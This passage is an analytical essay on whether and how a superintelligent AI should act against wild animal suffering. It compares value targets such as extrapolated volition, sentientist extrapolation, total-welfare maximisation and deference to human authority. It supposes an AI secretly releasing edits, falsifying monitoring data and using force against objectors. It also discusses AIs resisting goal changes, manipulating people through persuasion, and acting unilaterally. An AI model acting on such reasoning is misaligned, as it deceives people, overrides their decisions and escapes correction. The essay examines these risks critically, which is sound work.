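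The calculation favours intervention when applied to the whole planet. If eight billion people each suffered the equivalent of 100 hours a year, they would suffer 800 billion hours in total. Sparing each of Tomasik's 12 trillion vertebrates one hour a year would prevent 12 trillion hours of suffering, 15 times as much. The calculation would stop favouring intervention only if an hour of an animal's suffering mattered less than a fifteenth as much as an hour of a person's, or if the human losses were much worse than distress.

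If a superintelligent AI overrode human wishes in order to reduce wild animal suffering, it could seriously harm people. People depend on wild fish for food and on insects to pollinate crops, so a mistake could cause a famine. The AI might be able to supply food in other ways, but people would then rely on it to eat and would find it harder to remove. Communities that live by hunting or fishing would lose a way of life that compensation can't replace.

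People's distress at the plan might fade. Delon and Purves suggest that policies to end wild animal suffering could change people's values in ways that nobody can foresee. Children who grew up with painless nature might find the old kind horrifying. That would reduce the harm the plan did to people, but it wouldn't show that its opponents had been wrong, since the plan itself would have produced the approval.

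### Force and deception

If people are distressed only by what they know, the AI could avoid distressing them by releasing its edits secretly and falsifying the monitoring data. An AI that cared only about total welfare would do this if it were sure of never being caught. If people found out and tried to stop the plan, it would use force whenever the animals would gain more than the people would lose.

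Most people think deceiving or restraining someone needs a far stronger justification than disappointing them. For interventions that risk serious harm, Katz borrows a test from the philosopher Alasdair Cochrane. The intervention must be likely to achieve its end, cause the least harm of the viable alternatives, and bring benefits that justify any violation of basic rights. Katz applies the test to harming animals, but it works equally well for harm to people. An AI that used force would fail the test if it could have persuaded people, paid them or chosen a smaller plan.

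The test is easier to pass when many benefit, just as Johannsen's threshold for killing can be met when enough lives are at stake. Sebo warns that such cases, which we think of as tragic exceptions, might be the rule for wild animals because there are so many of them. If the AI gave equal weight to equal suffering, it would find gains almost everywhere that were large enough to justify lying to a village. People who want protection from such an AI have to hold that animals count for much less than humans, or that no number of beneficiaries can justify certain acts.

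Sebo also gives consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, some practical reasons for caution. People can't sustain unlimited altruism, and killing even for a good cause may make them less compassionate. An AI need not tire of altruism, so the first reason might not apply to it. But an AI could damage trust more than a human could. If people learned that a superintelligence had deceived them once, they would have no reason to believe its later reports, including reports that the animals were better off.

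### Uncertainty about sentientism

A perfect forecast of the valley would not show that sentientism is true. Suppose an AI gives sentientism a 70 percent chance of being right and gives a 30 percent chance to the view that wild nature is valuable too. If the plan is worth 100 on the first view and −400 on the second, its expected value is 70 − 120 = −50, so the AI should leave the valley alone even though it thinks sentientism is probably right. If the loss were 200, the expected value would be +10 and the AI should go ahead.

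There is no agreed way to measure suffering and wildness on one scale, so whoever chooses the units decides the result. Large numbers make this worse. If the value of the plan grows with every fish while the value of wildness does not, an AI that gave sentientism a 1 percent chance of being true might still conclude that the fish outweigh everything else. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord have suggested imagining a parliament instead, in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain. In this case, the 30 percent who value wildness would probably insist on keeping large regions wild and give way elsewhere, which is much more modest than redesigning the Earth.

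Katz (2023), in *Widely Agreeable Moral Principles Support Efforts to Reduce Wild Animal Suffering*, tries to avoid choosing between moral theories by starting from four principles that people of many views share: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting autonomy and acting justly. He argues that three of them support large-scale intervention, while the duty to avoid harm permits considering it carefully but probably does not permit lethal methods. He concludes that the burden of proof falls on opponents of intervention. His argument is addressed to environmental managers and policy makers, who already have authority over land and wildlife. Even if he is right about what they should do, an AI without such authority would still need it before intervening.

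### Acting now or waiting

Animals continue to suffer while people wait for agreement. Katz regards their situation as an emergency. He cites the philosophers Brister, Holbrook and Palmer, who argue that in dire emergencies policy makers should lean towards acting on incomplete information. But he admits that there is no emergency if success means reducing suffering at any time in the future.

Suppose an irreversible plan would add one unit of welfare a year if the AI is right and subtract one if it is wrong. The AI is 90 percent sure it is right, and 20 years of trials and public argument would settle the question. If the effects last until year 1,000, acting now brings 900 − 100 = 800 units on average. Waiting brings 0.9 × 980 = 882, because the AI would drop the plan if it turned out to be wrong. Acting now would be better only if the AI were more than 98 percent sure. If the effects lasted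 only until year 50, acting now would bring 40 units and waiting only 27. So the case for waiting is stronger the longer the effects last.

The number of animals does not affect this comparison. Twice as many fish would double both the loss from waiting and the loss from a mistake, so large numbers are not in themselves a reason to hurry. The 98 percent also has to account for every way of being wrong, including a bad measure of welfare and a false moral theory.

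Waiting is worthwhile only if people use the time to learn something. If each generation merely postponed the decision, the animals would suffer for no benefit, and the case for waiting would weaken as new arguments became less likely. In the meantime, the AI could offer measures that people already accept and can stop. Vaccination scored 5.65 in the British survey, and starting with it would reduce both the suffering and the pressure on the AI to act alone.

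### The unilateralist's curse

Good information and good intentions are less of a safeguard when several agents can each act alone. Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explain why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Suppose five laboratories could each release a gene drive that would in fact do more harm than good. Each studies the question independently and has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging the release to be good. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or about 59 percent, which leaves a 41 percent chance that at least one releases the drive. With 20 laboratories, that chance rises to about 88 percent. The most optimistic laboratory effectively decides for all of them, and it is especially likely to be mistaken.

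Bostrom and his colleagues recommend a principle of conformity, under which agents in this position defer to the group to some extent instead of acting on their own judgment. If releasing the drive required approval from at least three of the five laboratories, the chance of a wrong release would fall from 41 percent to under 1 percent. Requiring all five to approve would be too strict, because if each had a 10 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a good plan, there would be a 41 percent chance that at least one of them blocked it.

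The curse weakens if there is only one superintelligence and nobody else can carry out the plan. The chance of a wrong release is then the chance that this one AI is wrong, which might be very small on questions of fact. But a single mistaken approval is enough if the plan is irreversible. If the AI reconsidered the plan once a year, with an independent 10 percent chance of error each time, the risk after five years would again be 41 percent. The real risk would be lower because the AI would tend to reach the same judgment each year. It would still have reason to ask why so many informed people had rejected the plan.

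The unilateralist's curse returns if there are several superintelligences, especially if different companies or governments built them to value different things. A gene drive can cross borders, so one AI could decide the matter for all the others. If each of five AIs had a 0.1 percent chance of getting the ecology wrong, the chance that at least one did so would be only about 0.5 percent. But they might be much less reliable at weighing a frog's pain against a person's wishes, and a 10 percent chance of error there would bring the risk back to 41 percent. Five copies of one AI would probably all make the same mistake, so their risk would stay close to 10 percent.

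### Which sentientists could accept it

A sentientist who wants to maximise total welfare should sometimes accept unilateral action by an AI, even if it involves deception or force. The animals' suffering would have to count for a good fraction of what human suffering counts for, and the AI would have to measure it correctly. The AI would also have to be nearly certain about both the ecology and the ethics, have no less harmful way of winning people's consent, and have good reason to expect the plan's benefits to outweigh the harm from lost trust and any conflict. These conditions could all be met in principle, but near-certainty is the hardest because better measurements of animals wouldn't settle the moral questions. The same reasoning would also let an AI override people on any other subject where the expected gain in welfare was large enough.

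Rights-based sentientism would permit less. Cochrane holds that all sentient beings have a right to life and a right not to be made to suffer, and Katz argues that these rights create a duty to prevent natural harms where we can. On this view, nobody has a right that frogs go on suffering, so disappointing people who want that wrongs no one. But people do have rights against being deceived, coerced or shut out of decisions that govern their lives. The AI could therefore drop vaccine baits in a remote forest over the objections of people who live far away, but it would need a country's agreement to redesign the fisheries that feed it, unless the rights-based view allowed large enough benefits to outweigh people's rights. On Regan's version, the AI would have no duty to act against predation.

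Other sentientists are pluralists who care about self-government, fairness and trust as well as suffering. They see the scale of the suffering as a strong reason to act and people's refusal as a strong reason not to. They could accept an AI acting against the worst suffering without prior consent if persuasion had failed, the measure was reversible, and the AI acted openly and let people stop it. The AI would then be overriding people's wishes very little, because people who could stop the plan but chose to let it continue would have come close to agreeing to it.

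## What an AI would do under different value targets

An AI need not share the views of any of these sentientists. What it does about the valley depends on the values its developers manage to give it, which AI researchers call its value target. Suppose four AIs know everything about the valley, including that removing the 500 predators and using contraceptives would halve the suffering there. Each could also make gentler changes, such as releasing artificial prey. The first AI does what people would want on reflection, and the second counts the animals' wishes as well. The third adds up welfare directly, and the fourth obeys the decisions people actually make.

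### What people would want on reflection

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the American AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested the best-known target of this kind. He imagines that Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. In an obvious sense Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this kind of wanting Fred's volition.

A group's extrapolated volition is what the group would want if it knew more, thought longer and were more the people it wished to be. The last condition matters when people have wishes they would rather not have. Suppose Fred wants to kill a man out of hatred, but also believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his hatred. An AI that acted on Fred's extrapolated volition would not treat the killing as something he wants. An AI that acted on a group's extrapolated volition would use models of people's minds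 to work out what everyone in the group would want, and act where their wishes agreed.

Yudkowsky would have the AI extrapolate only human wishes, so animals would count only as far as people would care about them on reflection. He thinks people might then care more than they do now. He gives keeping chimpanzees in cages as an example of a practice that might later horrify us, and he would let people's extrapolated wishes settle whether chimpanzees should become citizens.

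For wild animals, much depends on whether people would still want to preserve nature after reflection. They would not if that wish rests on ignorance of the outcome or belief in a balance of nature. Reflection might also correct people's tendency to feel no more for a billion victims than for a thousand.

But Hettinger could know every fact about the valley and still find a planned world lonely. In the British survey, doubts about whether helping would work explained very little of the opposition to genetic manipulation. The participants had not reflected in anything like Yudkowsky's sense, so the survey is weak evidence about what they would want if they did. Reflection could even strengthen people's attachment to wild places, since those who study them often come to love them.

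The result might also depend on how the AI extrapolates. It could reach different conclusions depending on whether it models people as learning how tadpoles die before or after they hear the case for wildness. *CEV*, a utilitarian critique of the proposal, argues that there are astronomically many ways to extrapolate and that their results could differ wildly. Yudkowsky calls this kind of unpredictability "spread" and wants the AI to act less forcefully where it is high.

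### When people still disagree

Yudkowsky would weigh how strongly people hold their wishes as well as how many share them. Suppose 60 percent of people mildly favour editing the valley's animals, with a strength of 1, while 10 percent oppose it with a strength of 7. The opposition then outweighs the support by 70 to 60. He also proposed that preventing something should require less agreement than bringing it about. Under that rule, a minority devoted to wildness could probably stop the plan. In the same essay, he had doubts about the rule because it could make the programmers' first design too hard to replace.

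Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the proposal, explains what an AI should do where people's wishes differ. If people all want to avoid being killed but like different pizza toppings, the AI should prevent the killing and leave the toppings alone. This makes sense for pizza because letting people choose their own toppings harms nobody. If the AI also left the valley alone because people disagreed about it, the animals there would go on suffering for a total of ten million hours a year.

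The rule about strength also protects animals. Arbital argues that a small group strongly opposed to hurting animals should be able to prevent it, because few people would gain much from hurting them once a superintelligence existed. This is plausible for farm animals if the AI can make meat without them, but less plausible for wild animals, because people who love wild nature may care about keeping it as it is as much as animal advocates care about changing it. Wild animals would have no influence of their own, so advocates would have to use some of theirs to help them.

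Bargaining can also give too much power to people with cruel wishes. In the parliament that Bostrom and Ord suggested, delegates bargain knowing that if the talks fail, one of them, chosen at random, will decide the outcome. Suppose 99 percent of the delegates would choose an outcome worth +1, and 1 percent would choose one worth −100. Failed talks would then be worth 0.99 − 1 = −0.01 on average, so the majority would do better to give the 1 percent almost anything they demanded. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky credited this objection to Thomas Cederborg and accepted it as sufficient reason not to start the bargaining from a random choice.

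An AI following humanity's extrapolated volition would probably vaccinate the valley's deer and might release artificial prey, because few people have reason to object strongly to either. It would remove the predators only if most of people's attachment to wild nature disappeared on reflection. This value target typically fails when the AI preserves suffering because reflective people like the landscape where it occurs.

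Developers who feared this could build more compassion into the extrapolation, but they would then be choosing the answer themselves. The Effective Altruism Forum post *animal welfare concerns are dominated by post asi futures* similarly argues that simple fixes of this kind come close to steering how other people's preferences change. The problem may never arise, since *CEV* predicts that nobody will build an AI with this target.

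### Counting the animals' own wishes

Moret proposes Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition, under which the AI would try to do what all sentient beings, including animals, would agree they wanted if they had much longer to think in better circumstances. He argues that developers can't let the AI choose whom to include, because it needs a starting group before it can extrapolate what anyone would want.

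Moret uses an analogy to argue that an AI should extrapolate the values of a wider group than humans. We would reject a plan for the first superintelligence to extrapolate only the values of its company's chief executive, or only those of men. The chief executive might turn out, on reflection, to care about everyone equally, but the people left out would suffer if he didn't. Moret thinks animals are in the same position when an AI extrapolates only human values, and at greater risk. People tend to care less about beings that are unlike them, and factory farming shows how badly they treat animals for small benefits.

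One reply is that the excluded men and women could protest or build a rival AI, so including them helps keep the peace, while frogs can do neither. Moret answers that infants and people with severe disabilities can't either, and few people would leave them out. He adds that if developers in earlier centuries had included only those their society took seriously, they would have excluded many humans.

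The analogy is weaker on the question of what the excluded beings want. The AI could extrapolate the opinions of women left out of the group, but a tadpole wants food and the absence of pain, and has no opinion about predators or wildness. If the AI models a tadpole that can reason about ecology, the tadpole's conclusions may come mostly from the reasoning the AI has added. Moret accepts that nobody knows what a squirrel's extrapolated wishes would look like. He replies that people can't work out their own extrapolated wishes unaided either, and that every sentient being at least wants good experiences and not bad ones. That may be enough for wild animals, since most of the argument is about pain.

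### Animals that don't exist yet

Moret's AI would consult only the beings that exist at a given moment, adding new ones as they come into existence. He rejects the simpler rule of satisfying everyone who will exist after the AI has acted. Under that rule, the AI could create a trillion digital minds that wanted only a certain light to stay on. Keeping the light on would then satisfy nearly everyone, while the wishes of eight billion people would hardly count.

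In winter, the frog pond contains at most a few hundred adults. After the eggs hatch in spring, it may contain nearly 200,000 tadpoles, most of which will die before they grow up. An AI that consulted only living animals and planned the pond's future in winter would miss those with the most at stake, unless it expected to consult the tadpoles later and planned for what they would want.

The question of future animals matters more if people settle other planets. Moret warns that a civilisation guided only by human wishes might spread wild animal suffering through space. People might seed planets with life on purpose, or reshape them to look like the landscapes they love. Microbes on a badly cleaned spacecraft might also reach a planet and evolve into animals that can suffer. Wild populations sustain themselves, so the suffering could continue for as long as the planet stayed habitable.

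If the AI included the new animals as soon as they existed, he argues, it would almost certainly prevent their suffering, because they would strongly oppose it. This protection would come late, since microbes have no wishes and a contaminated planet would give the AI no one new to consult for perhaps hundreds of millions of years. The planet would also have to be within the AI's reach by then. Preventing the contamination itself would require beings alive today to care about it, as it would if the AI consulted only humans.

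### Predators, ants and coherence

Moret reports that Yudkowsky objects to including animals because their wishes might lead to results people would hate, and because including them would be unfair to people who don't want it. Predators are the obvious worry, since a wolf wants to hunt. Moret answers that the wolves' prey would have wishes too, and that the desire to avoid intense suffering is probably the strongest any being can have. In the valley, the wishes of the 500 predators would be weighed against those of a much larger number of prey.

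The same arithmetic is more troubling when humans are in the minority. When readers on LessWrong suggested that ants or dust mites might take over the AI's goals, Moret agreed that this could happen if the AI acted on the animals' current wishes. He said the result is less clear after extrapolation, because a model of a reflective ant might want very different things from an ant. The AI would also look for the outcome on which all the wishes agreed best, so it would drive humans extinct only if no physically possible outcome were more coherent and respected more human wishes. He thinks this is unlikely but admits it could happen.

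This reply works when everyone can have what they want. For example, artificial prey would let wolves hunt without harming deer. But land and energy are limited, and the reply gives people little protection when they need the same resources as ants. If quadrillions of beings agree on one use of a continent and eight billion want another, the more coherent outcome may be the one the quadrillions prefer. Moret would reduce the influence of small animals by multiplying the strength of their interests by the probability that they are sentient. An ant with a 10 percent chance of being sentient would then have a tenth as much influence, which doesn't help much against such numbers.

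In the valley, an AI with this target would probably intervene drastically. Moret expects the animals would want something like Pearce's plan to abolish suffering, unless they preferred to become more intelligent. The animals would outvote the few people who value nature's independence. The typical failure with this target is that very numerous beings decide everything, through wishes that the AI has largely had to construct for them.

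Moret also describes failures that are worse because the target is so ambitious. An AI that meant to create many happy digital minds but could not detect their suffering might create suffering on an enormous scale. If an error reversed the sign of its goal, the AI would pursue the opposite of what every sentient being wanted. An AI that was merely indifferent to animals would do neither. He also expects that trying to impose the target on people who preferred a human one might provoke a backlash that left animals worse off. He therefore claims only that there are strong reasons for his proposal, which other reasons may outweigh. The objections on LessWrong made him less confident that anyone should try the proposal.

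### Adding up welfare directly

Developers could also tell the AI to maximise the total welfare of all sentient beings. Wishes would then matter only through their effects on experience. The AI would need to know how much each animal's welfare counts, but not what a tadpole would want if it could reflect.

An AI's actions would depend heavily on how much weight it gave each animal's welfare. There are about 20 quadrillion ants, or 2.5 million for each person. If the AI counted an ant's welfare as much as a person's, human interests would barely affect its decisions. It would spend nearly all its effort feeding and healing ants, and might remove most people to free resources for more ants.

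However, few sentientists would give an ant and a person equal weight, because an ant may be capable of far less suffering. The table uses some other weights, assuming 8 billion people and roughly 100 trillion synapses (connections between nerve cells) for a human and 100 million for an ant.

| How the AI weighs an ant against a person | Weight of one ant | All ants compared with all people |
|---|---|---|
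| Equally | 1 | **2.5 million times as much** |
| By the logarithm of the number of synapses | 0.57 | **1.4 million times as much** |
| By the number of synapses | 1 in a million | **2.5 times as much** |
| By the resources each needs | 1 in 10 million | **A quarter as much** |

Ants outweigh humanity millions of times over only if each ant gets something close to the same weight as a person. Their welfare could matter on the same scale as humanity's even if each ant counted for much less. If the AI weighed ants by synapses and thought there was only a 10 percent chance that they felt anything, ants together would still count for a quarter as much as all people. Other insects and small sea animals would add to the total.

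Lower weights also don't stop the AI from replacing one species with another. Suppose an ant counts for a millionth of a person but needs only a ten-millionth of the resources. If both have good lives, a tonne of food produces ten times as much welfare when ants eat it. The AI should then replace people with ants, and ants with any smaller creature or digital mind that produced more welfare from the same resources. It would be indifferent between species only if their weights were exactly proportional to the resources they use. A designer could choose such weights, but it's hard to think of a moral reason for them.

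Like Curtin's argument, this one assumes that the AI counts possible beings as well as actual ones. An AI that counted only actual beings would still have to share resources between existing people and ants. It would also have difficulty accounting for the frogs, because almost any plan for the pond changes which frogs are born.

The weights could even favour having fewer ants. If most ants have bad lives, an AI maximising total welfare would prevent their births, as it would prevent the births of tadpoles that were going to die young. Whether it filled the Earth with ants or eliminated them would depend on how ants feel, which nobody knows today.

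### What such an AI would have to manage

An AI that tried to keep existing species while ending hunger, disease, predation and parasitism would have to control births everywhere. In species with many young, it would have to let almost every pair breed, with only about two young each, rather than sterilise most adults. A pair of salmon lays thousands of eggs, so if nearly all of them survived, one or two pairs could replace the whole run in a river. The next generation would be mostly siblings, and inbreeding among them would cause illness.

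Predators would need food they were willing to eat, and some snakes eat only food that moves. Some parasites can survive only in a living host, so the AI would have to grow tissue without nerves for them or let them die out.

The size of each population would depend on the AI's values. If every frog has a fixed weight, more frogs mean more welfare, so the AI would increase their numbers until crowding made total welfare fall. If each species has a fixed weight that its members share, a hundred frogs count for as much as a billion, so the AI would keep a small number in great comfort. In a wild pond, food shortages and disease would shrink an excessive population, but under the AI's management a mistake in the weights would last until somebody changed them.

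In the valley, the AI would carry out whichever plan produced the largest total, even if that meant replacing all the valley's animals. People's distress would count against a plan, but nobody could veto it. The AI's characteristic failure would be to sacrifice nearly everything else, possibly including humanity, to whatever the chosen weights favour.

An AI with a fixed goal might also be impossible to correct. Yudkowsky points out that such an AI will not let anyone change its goal, because the change would lead to less of what it now values. He objects to any plan that makes a few moral principles an AI's permanent goal, since the people who chose them may have left out things that matter. An AI following people's extrapolated volition could rewrite its own rules if they would want that on reflection.

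### Keeping to human authority

The fourth AI defers to people whatever it concludes about morality. It might be convinced that the plan for the valley is right, and would say so if asked, but it would do nothing if the people with authority over the valley decided to leave it alone. Arbital recommends something like this for the first superintelligence, which would carry out limited tasks that people set. It treats extrapolated volition as a target for a later superintelligence, because it is too complicated to get right on the first attempt.

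Developers' published rules for current models already lean towards deference. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models (2026) lists the welfare of non-human beings among the things a model should weigh, but gives higher priority to not undermining human oversight. OpenAI's Model Spec limits its models to goals that follow from their instructions. A model that followed either document could explain how much the frogs suffer, but would not edit them on its own initiative.

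An AI could be deferential and still care about animals. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, tried to give a small language model more concern for them. They wrote ANIMA, a 26-question test on topics such as farming and wildlife management. A second AI grades each answer pass or fail on up to 13 points, including whether it accounts for how many animals a choice affects and whether it acknowledges uncertainty.

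Researchers trained one copy of a model on about 3,000 documents that linked being a good AI assistant with compassion for animals. The documents were reports and policy papers that treated animal welfare as something competent institutions naturally consider, without telling the reader to care. They trained a second copy on a similar number of questions with compassionate answers. The copy trained on documents scored 76.8 percent on the ANIMA benchmark, and the other scored 40.4 percent.

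The advantage did not last when Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained both copies on ordinary questions unrelated to animals. After 2,500 examples the scores were 47.9 and 41.7 percent, and after 5,000 they were 52.2 and 51.7 percent, a difference small enough to be chance. The score of the copy that had earlier been trained on questions rose during this stage, which suggests that ANIMA partly measures how well a model answers questions of any kind.

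The comparison was also uneven, because the documents contained about 27 times as much relevant text as the answers. Brazilek and Tidmarsh used only one small model and had not checked whether human experts would agree with the AI's marks. The result shows that a developer can use a small amount of data to change how a model talks about animals, and that routine training afterwards can undo most of the change.

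They also found no significant change in the model's scores on tests of power-seeking and of corrigibility, meaning willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants an AI that cares about animals and accepts human authority. But the model was far too weak to do anything about wild animal suffering. To remain corrigible, a superintelligence that cared about animals would have to keep deferring to people while knowing that each year of obedience allowed five million hours of suffering among the valley's animals.

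### How deference could fail

An AI that defers to people could preserve wild animal suffering indefinitely. If there were a 2 percent chance each year that people approved the plan for the valley, approval would take 50 years on average, and the animals would suffer an extra 250 million hours in the meantime. If people became more attached to the valley as wild places grew rarer, the chance might fall each year and they might never approve the plan. They could also tell the AI to protect the valley from every change, and it would do so more effectively than any park service.

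An obedient AI could also increase suffering. If people told it to cover Mars with forests and fill them with animals, it could warn them that young animals would die there, but it would still carry out the order. Deference does not always favour wild nature, either. If a government told the AI to remove every predator from its territory, the AI would do so even if it thought the plan was wrong. Animals have no authority over the AI, so the outcome depends on the people who do.

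The AI could legitimately try to change people's minds with honest arguments. But if it were far better than humans at persuasion, it might get them to agree to anything. If it chose its arguments for their effect and left out whatever weakened its case, people would still give the orders, but the AI would in effect have decided what those orders were. A deferential AI would therefore have to limit how it argues as well as what it does.

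One advantage of deference over adding up welfare is that people can replace it. If they came to believe that animals' wishes should count, they could tell a deferential AI to adopt Moret's target, whereas an AI with fixed weights for ants and people would resist any change to those weights. Developers who are unsure which target is right therefore have a reason to begin with deference, even if they expect people to be slow to help wild animals. People could reduce the risk of endless delay by asking the AI for yearly reports on how the valley's animals are faring and by voting on the plan again every ten years.
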